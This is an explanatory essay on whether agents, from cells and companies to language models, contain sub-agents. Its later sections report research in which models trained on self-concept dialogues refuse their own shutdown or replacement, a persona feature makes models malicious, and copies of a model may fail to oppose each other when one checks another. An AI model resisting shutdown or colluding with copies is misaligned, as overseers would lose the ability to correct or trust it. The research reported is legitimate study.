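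*The Markov blankets of life* (Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues, 2018) uses this idea to describe living things within the theory of active inference. It divides a blanket into sensory states, through which the outside affects the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the outside. It argues that any living system has a blanket, and that things with blankets can assemble into a larger thing with its own blanket. On this view, an organism consists of nested blankets, from single cells up to the whole body, and the outermost blanket may include some of the organism's surroundings.

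Kirchhoff and his colleagues distinguish things that merely respond from things that act on a model of what will happen if they do one thing or another. Only the second kind are autonomous. Two pendulum clocks hanging from the same beam, which gradually fall into step, are an example of the first kind. They have blankets too, because each affects the other only through the beam. If every blanket enclosed an agent, nested agents would be nearly universal. So a blanket marks where to look for a model of the future, but agency depends on having the model.

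Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022) raised a more basic problem in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*. Pearl's blankets are part of a model, and a statistician uses them to work out which variables she can ignore. Work on active inference often treats blankets as real boundaries between an organism and its environment. Bruineberg and his colleagues argue that the mathematics doesn't justify this step, which needs further assumptions about what the world is like.

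Suppose, for example, that the cell's receptor activates the enzyme by releasing a messenger molecule. In a model that includes the messenger, the messenger is enough to shield the enzyme from everything outside. If a biologist leaves the messenger out, the receptor does the shielding, so the boundary moves from inside the cell to its surface even though nothing in the cell has changed. Every variable in this kind of model also has a blanket, so a spark plug has one too.

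David Krakauer and his colleagues avoid some of these problems in *The information theory of individuality* (2020). They don't begin with a list of organisms. They take measurements of a system over time, try different ways of grouping them, and look for groupings that carry information from their past into their future. One basic quantity is

I(S_t ; S_{t+1})

which is how many bits the state of a candidate S at one moment reveals about its state at the next. A flag that follows random gusts of wind scores zero, because where it points now tells us nothing about where it will point next. A light switch that is equally often on and off, and that stays as it is 90% of the time from one minute to the next, scores about 0.53 bits.

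Sometimes the past matters only in combination with the surroundings. Imagine a lamp with a button that reverses it, and passers-by who press the button half the time. Whether the lamp was on a minute ago doesn't tell us whether it is on now. But for someone who knows whether anybody pressed the button, it settles the question. One can measure this by assuming that the environment E is known:

I(S_t ; S_{t+1} | E_t)

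Krakauer and his colleagues distinguish three forms of individual, which they call organismal, colonial and driven, by how much each depends on its environment.

Individuals in this sense can be nested, and they don't need a skin or the ability to reproduce. A department may keep its budget, habits and rivalries after all its original staff have left, so it carries a lot of information forward, while a crowd on a station platform carries very little from one day to the next. This distinction is more useful than whether something has a Markov blanket, because the crowd has one too, formed by the people around its edge. But the light switch and the lamp also carry information forward. The theory identifies things that last, and we still have to determine whether any of them pursue goals.

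### Whether it is conscious

Some people would say a part is an agent in its own right only if it has conscious experience of its own. By that standard, several theories of consciousness rule out nested agents almost by definition.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam proposed in *The Nature of Mental States* (1967) that being in pain is a matter of how an organism is organised, not what it is made of. He added the condition that no organism capable of feeling pain can be divided into parts that each have the kind of organisation pain requires. He introduced this condition to exclude cases like a swarm of bees, which might otherwise count as a single thing that feels pain.

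Neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory has a similar rule, called the exclusion postulate. The theory uses a quantity called Φ, which measures how far a system's causal powers go beyond those of its parts taken separately. Where systems overlap, only the one with the highest Φ is conscious. Suppose two people in conversation have a Φ of 10 each and the pair has a Φ of 3. (These numbers are invented, because nobody can calculate Φ for a brain.) Each person is conscious, but the pair isn't. If they became so closely connected that the pair's Φ rose to 11, the pair would become conscious and neither person would be conscious any more.

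Under Putnam's condition, a whole can't feel pain if its parts can, so the parts always take precedence. Under the exclusion postulate, only the most integrated level is conscious, so a person's neurons could be unconscious because she is conscious, or she could be unconscious because her society is conscious.

In *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (2015), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that such bans are unmotivated and have strange consequences. Putnam gives little reason for his condition beyond the wish to exclude swarms. Schwitzgebel imagines a tiny conscious organism that gets into someone's brain and does the work of one neuron. The person might behave exactly as before and still say that she was conscious, yet Putnam's condition implies that she would stop feeling anything because one tiny part of her was conscious.

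Supporters of integrated information theory have more of a defence than Putnam, because they derive exclusion from a claim about experience itself. They say that every experience is definite, containing what it contains and nothing more, so the system that has it must have definite borders too. But one experience having a definite border doesn't obviously prevent another, with its own border, from existing inside it. For example, a village and the country that contains it can both have precise borders.

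Even if the bans are right, they apply only to consciousness, and a company can act without feeling anything. They matter to this debate only if we assume that every agent must be conscious. On that assumption, a conscious person could have no sub-agents, because the bans would rule out any conscious parts.

### The verdicts side by side

The table applies the tests to several wholes and parts. The last column assumes that one of the bans on nested consciousness is correct.

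| | Do goals predict it? | Is it strategic? | Could its choice be uniquely best? | Does it have a statistical boundary? | Is it conscious? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd | Rarely | No | Yes, too easily | Yes, but it carries little forward | Not if its members are |
| Ant colony | Often | Doubtful | Yes, too easily | Yes | Not if the ants are |
| Cell in a body | Depends on the cell | No | Yes, too easily | Yes | Not if the person is |
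| Hemisphere of an intact brain | Not much better than the person's goals do | No sign of it | Yes, too easily | Yes, but with many connections across it | Not if the person is |
| Hemisphere after a complete cut | What it knows does, on some tasks | Perhaps | Yes, too easily | Yes | Disputed |
| Company department | Yes | Yes | Yes, too easily | Yes | Not if its staff are |

The tests give the most consistent results for the crowd and the department. A crowd passes only the tests that nearly everything passes. Because a department can use its employees' intelligence to understand its situation, it's not surprising that it passes every test except the one for consciousness.

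These standards differ most in how they classify cells, and that difference has the largest effect on the number of sub-agents. A human body has roughly 30 trillion cells. By the standard of Markov blankets, or of Kosoy's model as it stands, every one qualifies as a sub-agent. If we ask whether goals predict what a cell does, we can probably exclude red blood cells, which make up more than four fifths of the total, leaving at most about five trillion. If sub-agents have to be strategic, no cell qualifies.

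So when Levin calls a body a collective of agents and an opponent says it has only working parts, they may agree about every experiment. The easy tests make nesting nearly universal, but only because they count even chains and light switches as agents. Ngo's test makes nesting rare below the level of animals and people. If agency requires consciousness and no conscious being can contain another, then no conscious agent can have sub-agents. The most useful test is whether attributing goals to a part predicts its behavior better than the alternatives do, because the answers vary from case to case and can change with new evidence.

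### Predicting behaviour nobody has seen yet

Almost any goal can be made to fit what a part has already done if we choose the goal afterwards. The superstition about rain fits the two coin tosses perfectly, but it doesn't help predict what the players will do tomorrow. A fair test should therefore record each model's prediction before the part meets a new situation, and use a situation where the predictions differ.

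Ants show how much the choice of situation matters. When someone blocks a trail, the colony finds another, as one would expect whether the colony's goal is food or the ants simply wander until they find a new trail. In a more revealing experiment, Simon Goss and his colleagues (1989) gave colonies of Argentine ants one long path to food and added a much shorter one half an hour later. An efficient forager would have switched, but the colonies mostly kept to the long path because its scent trail was already strong. In this situation, the ants' rules predicted the colonies' behavior better than the goal of getting food did.

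One could still claim that the colony has the goal by saying it didn't know about the short path. That is a reasonable explanation of an agent's behavior only if it leads to a further prediction, such as what would make the colony discover the path.

A part of a larger agent can be modeled in three ways: as a mechanism, as serving the larger agent's goal, or as a sub-agent with its own goal. Suppose a sales department earns a bonus for contracts signed by the end of December, whether or not the customers ever pay. The mechanism model predicts that the staff will follow the sales manual all year. The model based on the company's goal predicts that they will turn away customers who can't pay. The sub-agent model predicts that they will rush to sign customers who may not pay in December. If the company then moves the deadline to March and the rush moves too, the sub-agent model has predicted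 something that the other two did not.

A sub-agent model is usually more complicated than a model with only the company's goal, so its predictions must be better by enough to justify the added complexity. If it gives what happens a probability of 80% each time, and the best competing model gives 20%, then each new case favours it by log₂(0.8/0.2) = 2 bits. If it takes ten more bits to describe, it needs more than five such cases to come out ahead. A reader of Kulveit's dialogue suggested going further and searching for the division of a system into agents that best predicts its behaviour. If the best division had only one agent, this would be evidence that the system has no sub-agents worth naming.

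But a sub-agent can go unnoticed for a long time. If a department and its company always want the same thing, you can predict everything the department does from the company's goal alone. To find out whether the department has a goal of its own, someone has to bring the two into conflict, as the badly designed bonus did. This is easy in a company but much harder in an intact brain, where nobody can reward one part separately. Researchers may instead have to examine the part's mechanism directly to see whether anything in it represents a goal.

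## Whether trained AI systems develop sub-agents

Researchers can examine an artificial neural network far more thoroughly than a brain, because they can record every number in it, change some of them and run it again on the same question. The large language models behind chatbots are complex by most standards, since they can translate, write programs and solve mathematical problems. Developers train each model as a whole network instead of assembling it from working agents. Models first learn to predict the next word in a huge amount of human text, and many later learn to earn rewards. Finding sub-agents in such a network would show that learning can produce them without assembly. A network without sub-agents could refute the claim about origins if it is a general agent.

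### A discussion inside one model

Reasoning models are language models trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue that this text often resembles a discussion among several people, and that the discussion partly explains why these models do well. They gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to four models trained to follow instructions but not to reason at length. The most useful comparisons are between models that share a base model, DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3 and QwQ-32B with Qwen-2.5-32B.

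The researchers used another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to count four conversational behaviours in the reasoning: asking and answering a question, shifting to a different perspective, conflict between perspectives, and reconciling them. After adjusting for text length, repeated questions and answers were 34.5 percentage points more common in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning than in DeepSeek-V3's, and shifts of perspective were 21.3 points more common. For QwQ-32B and its counterpart, the differences were 45.9 and 37.8 points. These behaviours were more common on harder problems. The researchers estimate that conversational behaviour and the emotional roles that go with it, such as disagreeing, account for more than 20% of the reasoning models' advantage in accuracy.

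Gemini also estimated how many perspectives each text contained, filled in a short personality questionnaire for each one, and assigned every word to one of them. It found five perspectives in DeepSeek-R1's work on a chemistry problem, including a sceptical one that checked assumptions and another that recalled similar reactions. The perspectives within a reasoning model's text varied more in agreeableness and neuroticism than those within another model's text, but less in conscientiousness.

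The researchers tested Gemini's judgement on 1,196 human debates with the speakers' names removed. Its estimates of the number of speakers correlated well with the real numbers (0.86), and it assigned 82% of the words to the right person when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four. But every debate had at least two speakers, so this test can't show how often Gemini would find several perspectives in the writing of one person thinking hard. Essays by single authors who raise objections to their own arguments would be a better test.

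### Altering the discussion

The researchers also changed the discussion from inside. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a network's activity into thousands of features, many of which correspond to something recognisable. In a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1, they looked for features that are mostly active in conversations, and chose number 30,939 of 32,768, which responds to expressions of surprise or realisation such as "Oh!" They then added this feature to the activity of one of the network's middle layers every time the model produced a word:

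h′ = h + s × d

Here h is the layer's normal activity, d is the feature's direction, and s is the strength of the change. The model attempted 1,024 arithmetic puzzles, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4. It solved 27.1% without the change, 54.8% when s was 10 and 23.8% when s was −10. Adding the feature increased all four conversational behaviours.

The gain shows that something connected with the feature helps the model reason, but it doesn't show that the model is having a conversation. A person working alone also says "Oh!" when she notices a mistake. Adding the feature made the model check its results nearly six more times per puzzle and made it more likely to abandon an approach that wasn't working. Kim and colleagues' statistical analysis attributes only a minority of the gain to such strategies. The rest could come from a discussion or from something else that nobody measured.

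Next, they trained a small base model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on the same kind of puzzle with the reward

R = 0.9 × accuracy + 0.1 × correct format

where each term is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Nothing in this reward favours conversation. Over 250 steps of training, accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58%, and questions and conflicts became more frequent. By step 120, Gemini identified two characters in the reasoning, which referred to themselves as "we". Reconciliation hardly increased, so the characters seem to have competed more than they came to agreements.

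In another experiment, the researchers gave some models preliminary training on 500 puzzles that two to four characters solved in a dialogue, and gave others the same puzzles with solutions in a single voice. All of them then learned by reward, with these results:

| Model | Training step | Accuracy after dialogues | Accuracy after monologues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 40 | 38% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 70 | 11% | 5% |
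| Llama-3.2-3B | 150 | 40% | 18% |

The models that had seen dialogues clearly learned faster, but it is less clear that they ended up better. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* says in its main text that they did, and in one caption that both kinds of model eventually converge. The abstract of the ICML 2026 version claims only that dialogues speed up learning compared with base models.

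### Speakers or a style of writing

Kim and colleagues leave open whether the reasoning is a discussion among simulated people or one mind's simulation of a discussion. The difference is important in deciding whether the model contains sub-agents. A novelist can write a quarrel between two characters, and readers can predict what each will say from what that character wants, but few people would say the novelist is made of her characters.

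A simpler explanation is that the models reproduce the form of human dialogue because their base models were trained on arguments, lessons and online discussions before they were rewarded for solving puzzles. People often find mistakes by disagreeing with someone, so a model rewarded for finding mistakes may start to write as people do when they disagree. This would explain why conversational behaviour increases without being rewarded directly. The experiments can't rule this out, because every model in them had learned from human text. A network that developed several voices without any training on conversations would be much stronger evidence of sub-agents.

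The comparison with monologues suggests that the dialogue form matters, since both groups of models saw the same problems and answers. But in the paper's examples, the characters in the dialogue make mistakes and correct each other, while the monologue goes straight to the answer and confirms it. The models may have benefited from seeing corrections, whoever made them. Someone could test this by training a model on monologues in which the speaker makes mistakes and corrects them.

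A voice is a sub-agent only if a goal of its own predicts what it does better than the whole model's goal does. The sceptical voice in the chemistry problem looks for errors, but so would a single agent that wanted the right answer. Researchers would have some reason to attribute a separate goal to the voice if it kept looking for ways to go on checking when further checking wasted time and lost reward. The study shows specialised processing in a form that people associate with separate speakers, but it doesn't show a voice behaving in this way.

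### Personas that a feature can switch on

Other researchers have found features that change a model's character. Miles Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to give bad advice on narrow subjects such as health or car maintenance. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions too. Using a sparse autoencoder, they found that a feature they called a "toxic persona" had become more active. Adding it to the original model produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the retrained model made such answers rarer. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes directions in a network's activity that make a model more malicious, flattering or inclined to invent facts.

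Goals play a clearer role here than in the reasoning study. Once the toxic persona is active, supposing that the model wants to do harm helps predict its answers on subjects its training never covered. But this goal belongs to the whole model while the feature is active, not to a part of it. The feature is a direction in the network's activity, and turning it up is more like getting a person drunk than waking a second person inside her. One persona takes over from another, as with Mead's professor and logger. Personas would be better candidates for sub-agents if two were active at once and the model's answers depended on which prevailed.

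### A workspace without separate workers

Global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness, sounds more like a society of parts. It holds that the brain has many specialised processors that mostly work in isolation, and that people become conscious of information when it enters a workspace that all the processors can read. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Anthropic's Claude models.

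They began by looking for information that a model is ready to put into words. For each layer of the network, they calculated

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_layer

Here h_layer is the activity in that layer, and h_final is the activity in the last layer, which the model uses to produce its next word. The derivative measures how much a small change in the earlier activity would change the final activity, at the same word or a later one. Averaging over 1,000 texts separates a general readiness to output a word from effects specific to one sentence. This gives one pattern of activity for each word in the model's vocabulary. The researchers use the term "J-space" for activity that combines a small number of these patterns.

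The J-space does more than prepare words. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the global workspace theory of the brain, describe several of the experiments. When a model calculated 3² − 2 while writing an unrelated sentence, the J-space contained 9 and then 7. In another experiment, researchers replaced the J-space pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" as the model read a Spanish passage. The model then identified the language as French and gave "Bonjour" as its word for hello, but it still continued the passage in Spanish. Flexible reasoning therefore depended on the J-space, unlike the routine production of Spanish. The J-space accounts for less than 10% of the variation in activity in any layer.

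This is good evidence of a division between shared information and automatic processing, but not of sub-agents, because whatever reads from a workspace doesn't need goals. A printer can read from a computer's memory, for example, and it has no goals. Gurnee and colleagues say that they don't claim to have found the separate, specialised processors of the brain theory, and that language models have no obviously separable input processors. Dehaene and Naccache point out that even the J-space uses the same units that carry the rest of the network's information, whereas their theory predicts that the brain has dedicated neurons for its workspace.

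The base model already has a workspace, but after the training that turns it into an assistant, the workspace also contains the assistant's reactions to a message while the model is still reading it. When researchers began the model's reply with text that went against its preferences, the word "BUT" appeared in the J-space. When the model failed to suppress a thought when told to, "damn" appeared. Dehaene and Naccache regard this as a preliminary sign that the model monitors itself. If this is the beginning of a self, it came from training a whole network to behave as one character rather than from an agreement among sub-agents.

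### Managers and workers

Researchers have long built hierarchies into learning systems deliberately. In *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (1993), Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton described a program that learned to find a goal in a maze using several levels of managers. Each manager assigned a sub-manager below it an area to go to. The sub-manager earned a reward for obeying, even when this brought the program no closer to the goal, and it didn't need to be given the reason for the order.

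Such a sub-manager is a good candidate for a sub-agent, because its goal can conflict with the program's. If its manager mistakenly sends it to the north-east of the maze, it will look for ways to get there, even though the program would do better elsewhere. But it has this goal because Dayan and Hinton gave it its own reward, so while the program shows that an agent can have sub-agents, it doesn't show that learning produces them.

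Hierarchical programs often learn difficult tasks faster than others. Ofir Nachum and colleagues (2019) studied why in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, training simulated four-legged robots to find their way through mazes and push blocks. Most of the benefit came from better exploration. A robot that pursues a subgoal for a while travels further than one that chooses each small movement afresh, so it finds more rewards. Programs without a hierarchy did about as well when the researchers gave them a similar way to explore, which suggests that capable learners may not need a hierarchy.

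More recent work has looked for levels in networks that were not designed to have them. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict sequences of behaviour in simple simulated worlds, then trained a second network to control the first one's internal activity. The second network found settings that each produced a long stretch of meaningful behaviour, and learned when to switch between them. This suggests that a network trained as a whole can acquire something like subgoals. But each setting is a state of the first network, much like a persona, and only one operates at a time. The researchers had also designed the second network to find and choose among such settings.

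### Will advanced intelligence be social?

Some researchers expect the most capable AI systems to consist of many agents. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that advanced AI will be "plural, social, and deeply entangled" with people, and that the idea of a single, enormous artificial mind is almost certainly wrong. They think earlier leaps in intelligence also came from new kinds of social organisation. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew, and language let each generation build on what the last one knew. Writing and bureaucracy let people coordinate over periods longer than a lifetime, even though a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't understand what the whole system did for the economy.

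They expect AI agents to copy themselves, give the copies different subtasks and combine the results. A perspective inside an agent might even start its own society when it meets a problem it can't solve, which would create several levels of nesting. They conclude that people should spend as much effort on institutions for AI agents as on the agents themselves. A court, for example, works because "judge" and "jury" are well-defined roles, whoever fills them.

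Evans and colleagues base part of their case on the study of reasoning models, which two of them helped write, but they describe its results more strongly than the study does. They say the conversational structure causally accounts for the models' advantage in accuracy, while the study estimated that it accounts for a little over a fifth of that advantage. They also say the perspectives reconcile, although reconciliation barely increased when the researchers rewarded accuracy alone. Their historical examples mostly concern people's relations with other people, so the examples aren't evidence that each person is made of smaller agents. They describe every parameter of a language model as a "compressed residue of communicative exchange", which fits the simpler explanation of the voices at least as well as their own.

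The network scientist Petter Holme replied in a friendly blog post, *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*. He agrees that groups can be more intelligent than their members, but says they can also be more stupid. Science now produces less for each unit of effort, for example, so adding more people doesn't reliably add more intelligence. Perhaps collective intelligence brought humanity to what it knows today, and collective stupidity now cancels out any further gains. If so, AI agents that learned from humans could get stuck at the same point. Holme doesn't claim that this is true, only that nobody knows which story is. He would prefer to stop arguing from analogies with human society, because commercial pressure could soon make AI very different from it. He also distrusts promises of breakthroughs from people with an interest in them. (All three authors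 of the essay belong to a research team at Google.)

### One agent against several

Experiments can test part of this disagreement. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work separately and the system combines their results. In a decentralised team they talk to each other, in a centralised one a coordinator assigns the work and checks it, and a hybrid team has a coordinator as well as direct conversation. The researchers tested 260 combinations of model, team and task, and gave every system the same tools, instructions and total amount of computation. These are some of the changes compared with a single agent:

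| Task | Kind of team | Change in performance |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | Centralised | +80.8% |
| Browsing the web | Decentralised | +9.2% |
| Planning in a game | All four kinds | −39% to −70% |

These percentages are relative. If a single agent succeeded at 30 tasks out of 100, an increase of 80.8% would mean about 54 successes and a decrease of 70% would mean 9.

Teams did well on tasks they could split into independent parts, such as looking up a company's sales and its debts, but badly when each step depended on the ones before. A single agent keeps all its work in one memory, whereas team members lose information when they summarise their work for each other, and each has less computation. Mistakes also spread through teams. By the researchers' measure, teams whose members worked independently multiplied errors 17.2 times, while centralised teams multiplied them only 4.4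 times because the coordinator caught some.

Extra agents also tended to worsen performance on tasks where a single agent was already right more than 45% of the time. As models improve, they will pass this level on more tasks, so teams of agents may become less useful for any given task, although people may also give them harder tasks. The researchers' statistical model explains only about 37% of the variation in performance, but it correctly predicted the best design for 87% of the configurations the researchers had held back to test it. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) points out that such principles came from tests without a user, and concludes that when agents serve users, the burden of proof is on those who want several agents.

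These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that more capable systems always need more agents. Whether a team helps depends on the structure of the task. Adding more agents around the single agents often made performance worse, but that doesn't show that the single agents had no sub-agents within them.

### What counts as one AI?

So far it has been easy to say which system is the whole agent, but for AI this is often unclear. In *The Pando Problem* (2025), Jan Kulveit compares AI systems to Pando, a grove of about 47,000 aspen trunks in Utah that are genetically identical and share one root system. Someone can cut down one trunk without felling the others, so each trunk is in a sense an individual, but so is the whole grove.

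A person talking to a chatbot might be talking to any of several things. One is the conversation, which begins with her first message and develops its own habits as it goes on. Another is the weights, the numbers adjusted in training, which can run a huge number of conversations at once. A third is the model family, which keeps its name and manner when its developers replace the weights. A fourth is a character. Kulveit notes that the same weights could support both the helpful character called Claude and a sneaky one he calls Fraud. He thinks developers could probably also recreate a character on different weights by training another model on enough records of what the character said. A human's body, memories and character almost always stay together, so people rarely have to decide which of them is the person.

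Conversations that run on the same weights normally have no information about each other, so the case for calling the weights one agent and the conversations its sub-agents is weak. Treating them all as one agent helps predict the habits they share, but it doesn't help predict a joint plan. The conversations would have a better claim to be parts of a larger agent if they acted together. Kulveit thinks this could happen without any communication between them, because a model that expects similar models to behave in a certain way could take this as a reason to behave that way itself.

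Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, tested what happens when a model learns a particular answer. They trained five open models on 1,200 short dialogues that defined "I" as the weights, and trained further copies to define it as the running process, the model family, the goal or the preferences. The dialogues contained no wishes or plans. The researchers then described an identical copy of the model running elsewhere and asked whether it was the same self. They also asked each model whether to approve its own shutdown and replacement, either by an identical copy or by an unrelated system. The average results were:

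| What "I" means | An identical copy is me | Approves replacement by the copy | Approves replacement by an unrelated system |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special training | Under 1% | 47% | 58% |
| Weights | 70% | 74% | 18% |
| Model family | 39% | 74% | 28% |
| Goal | 80% | 95% | 52% |
| Preferences | 83% | 84% | 13% |
| Running process | 0% | 11% | 5% |

The models' choices mostly followed from the definitions. Models trained to identify with their weights usually approved a shutdown if the same weights survived elsewhere. Those trained to identify with the running process nearly always refused, since that process would end either way. Models that identified with their family, goal or preferences chose to train a more capable successor as their own continuation in 43% to 48% of cases, compared with 4% for models without this training.

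Hao and Ho measured choices between options in imaginary situations, not attempts to do anything, and they trained each version only once, so the study doesn't show that any of these models has a self. It does suggest that nothing about a network determines where its self ends, since a small amount of text changed where the models placed that boundary. In Mead's theory, a child also learns from others what counts as herself, but her body limits the possible answers much more.

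The question matters in practice because some plans for AI safety set AI systems against each other, for instance by having one check another's work. To show why this may be difficult, Kulveit suggests holding a toothpick in each hand and making the hands fence. A real fight is hard to produce because whatever controls the right hand knows too much about the left. Two copies of a model might have the same difficulty opposing each other, even if each conversation looks like a separate individual. Kulveit recommends that researchers check whether their conclusions still hold if the individual is the conversation, the weights, the model family or the character, or if there is no stable self.
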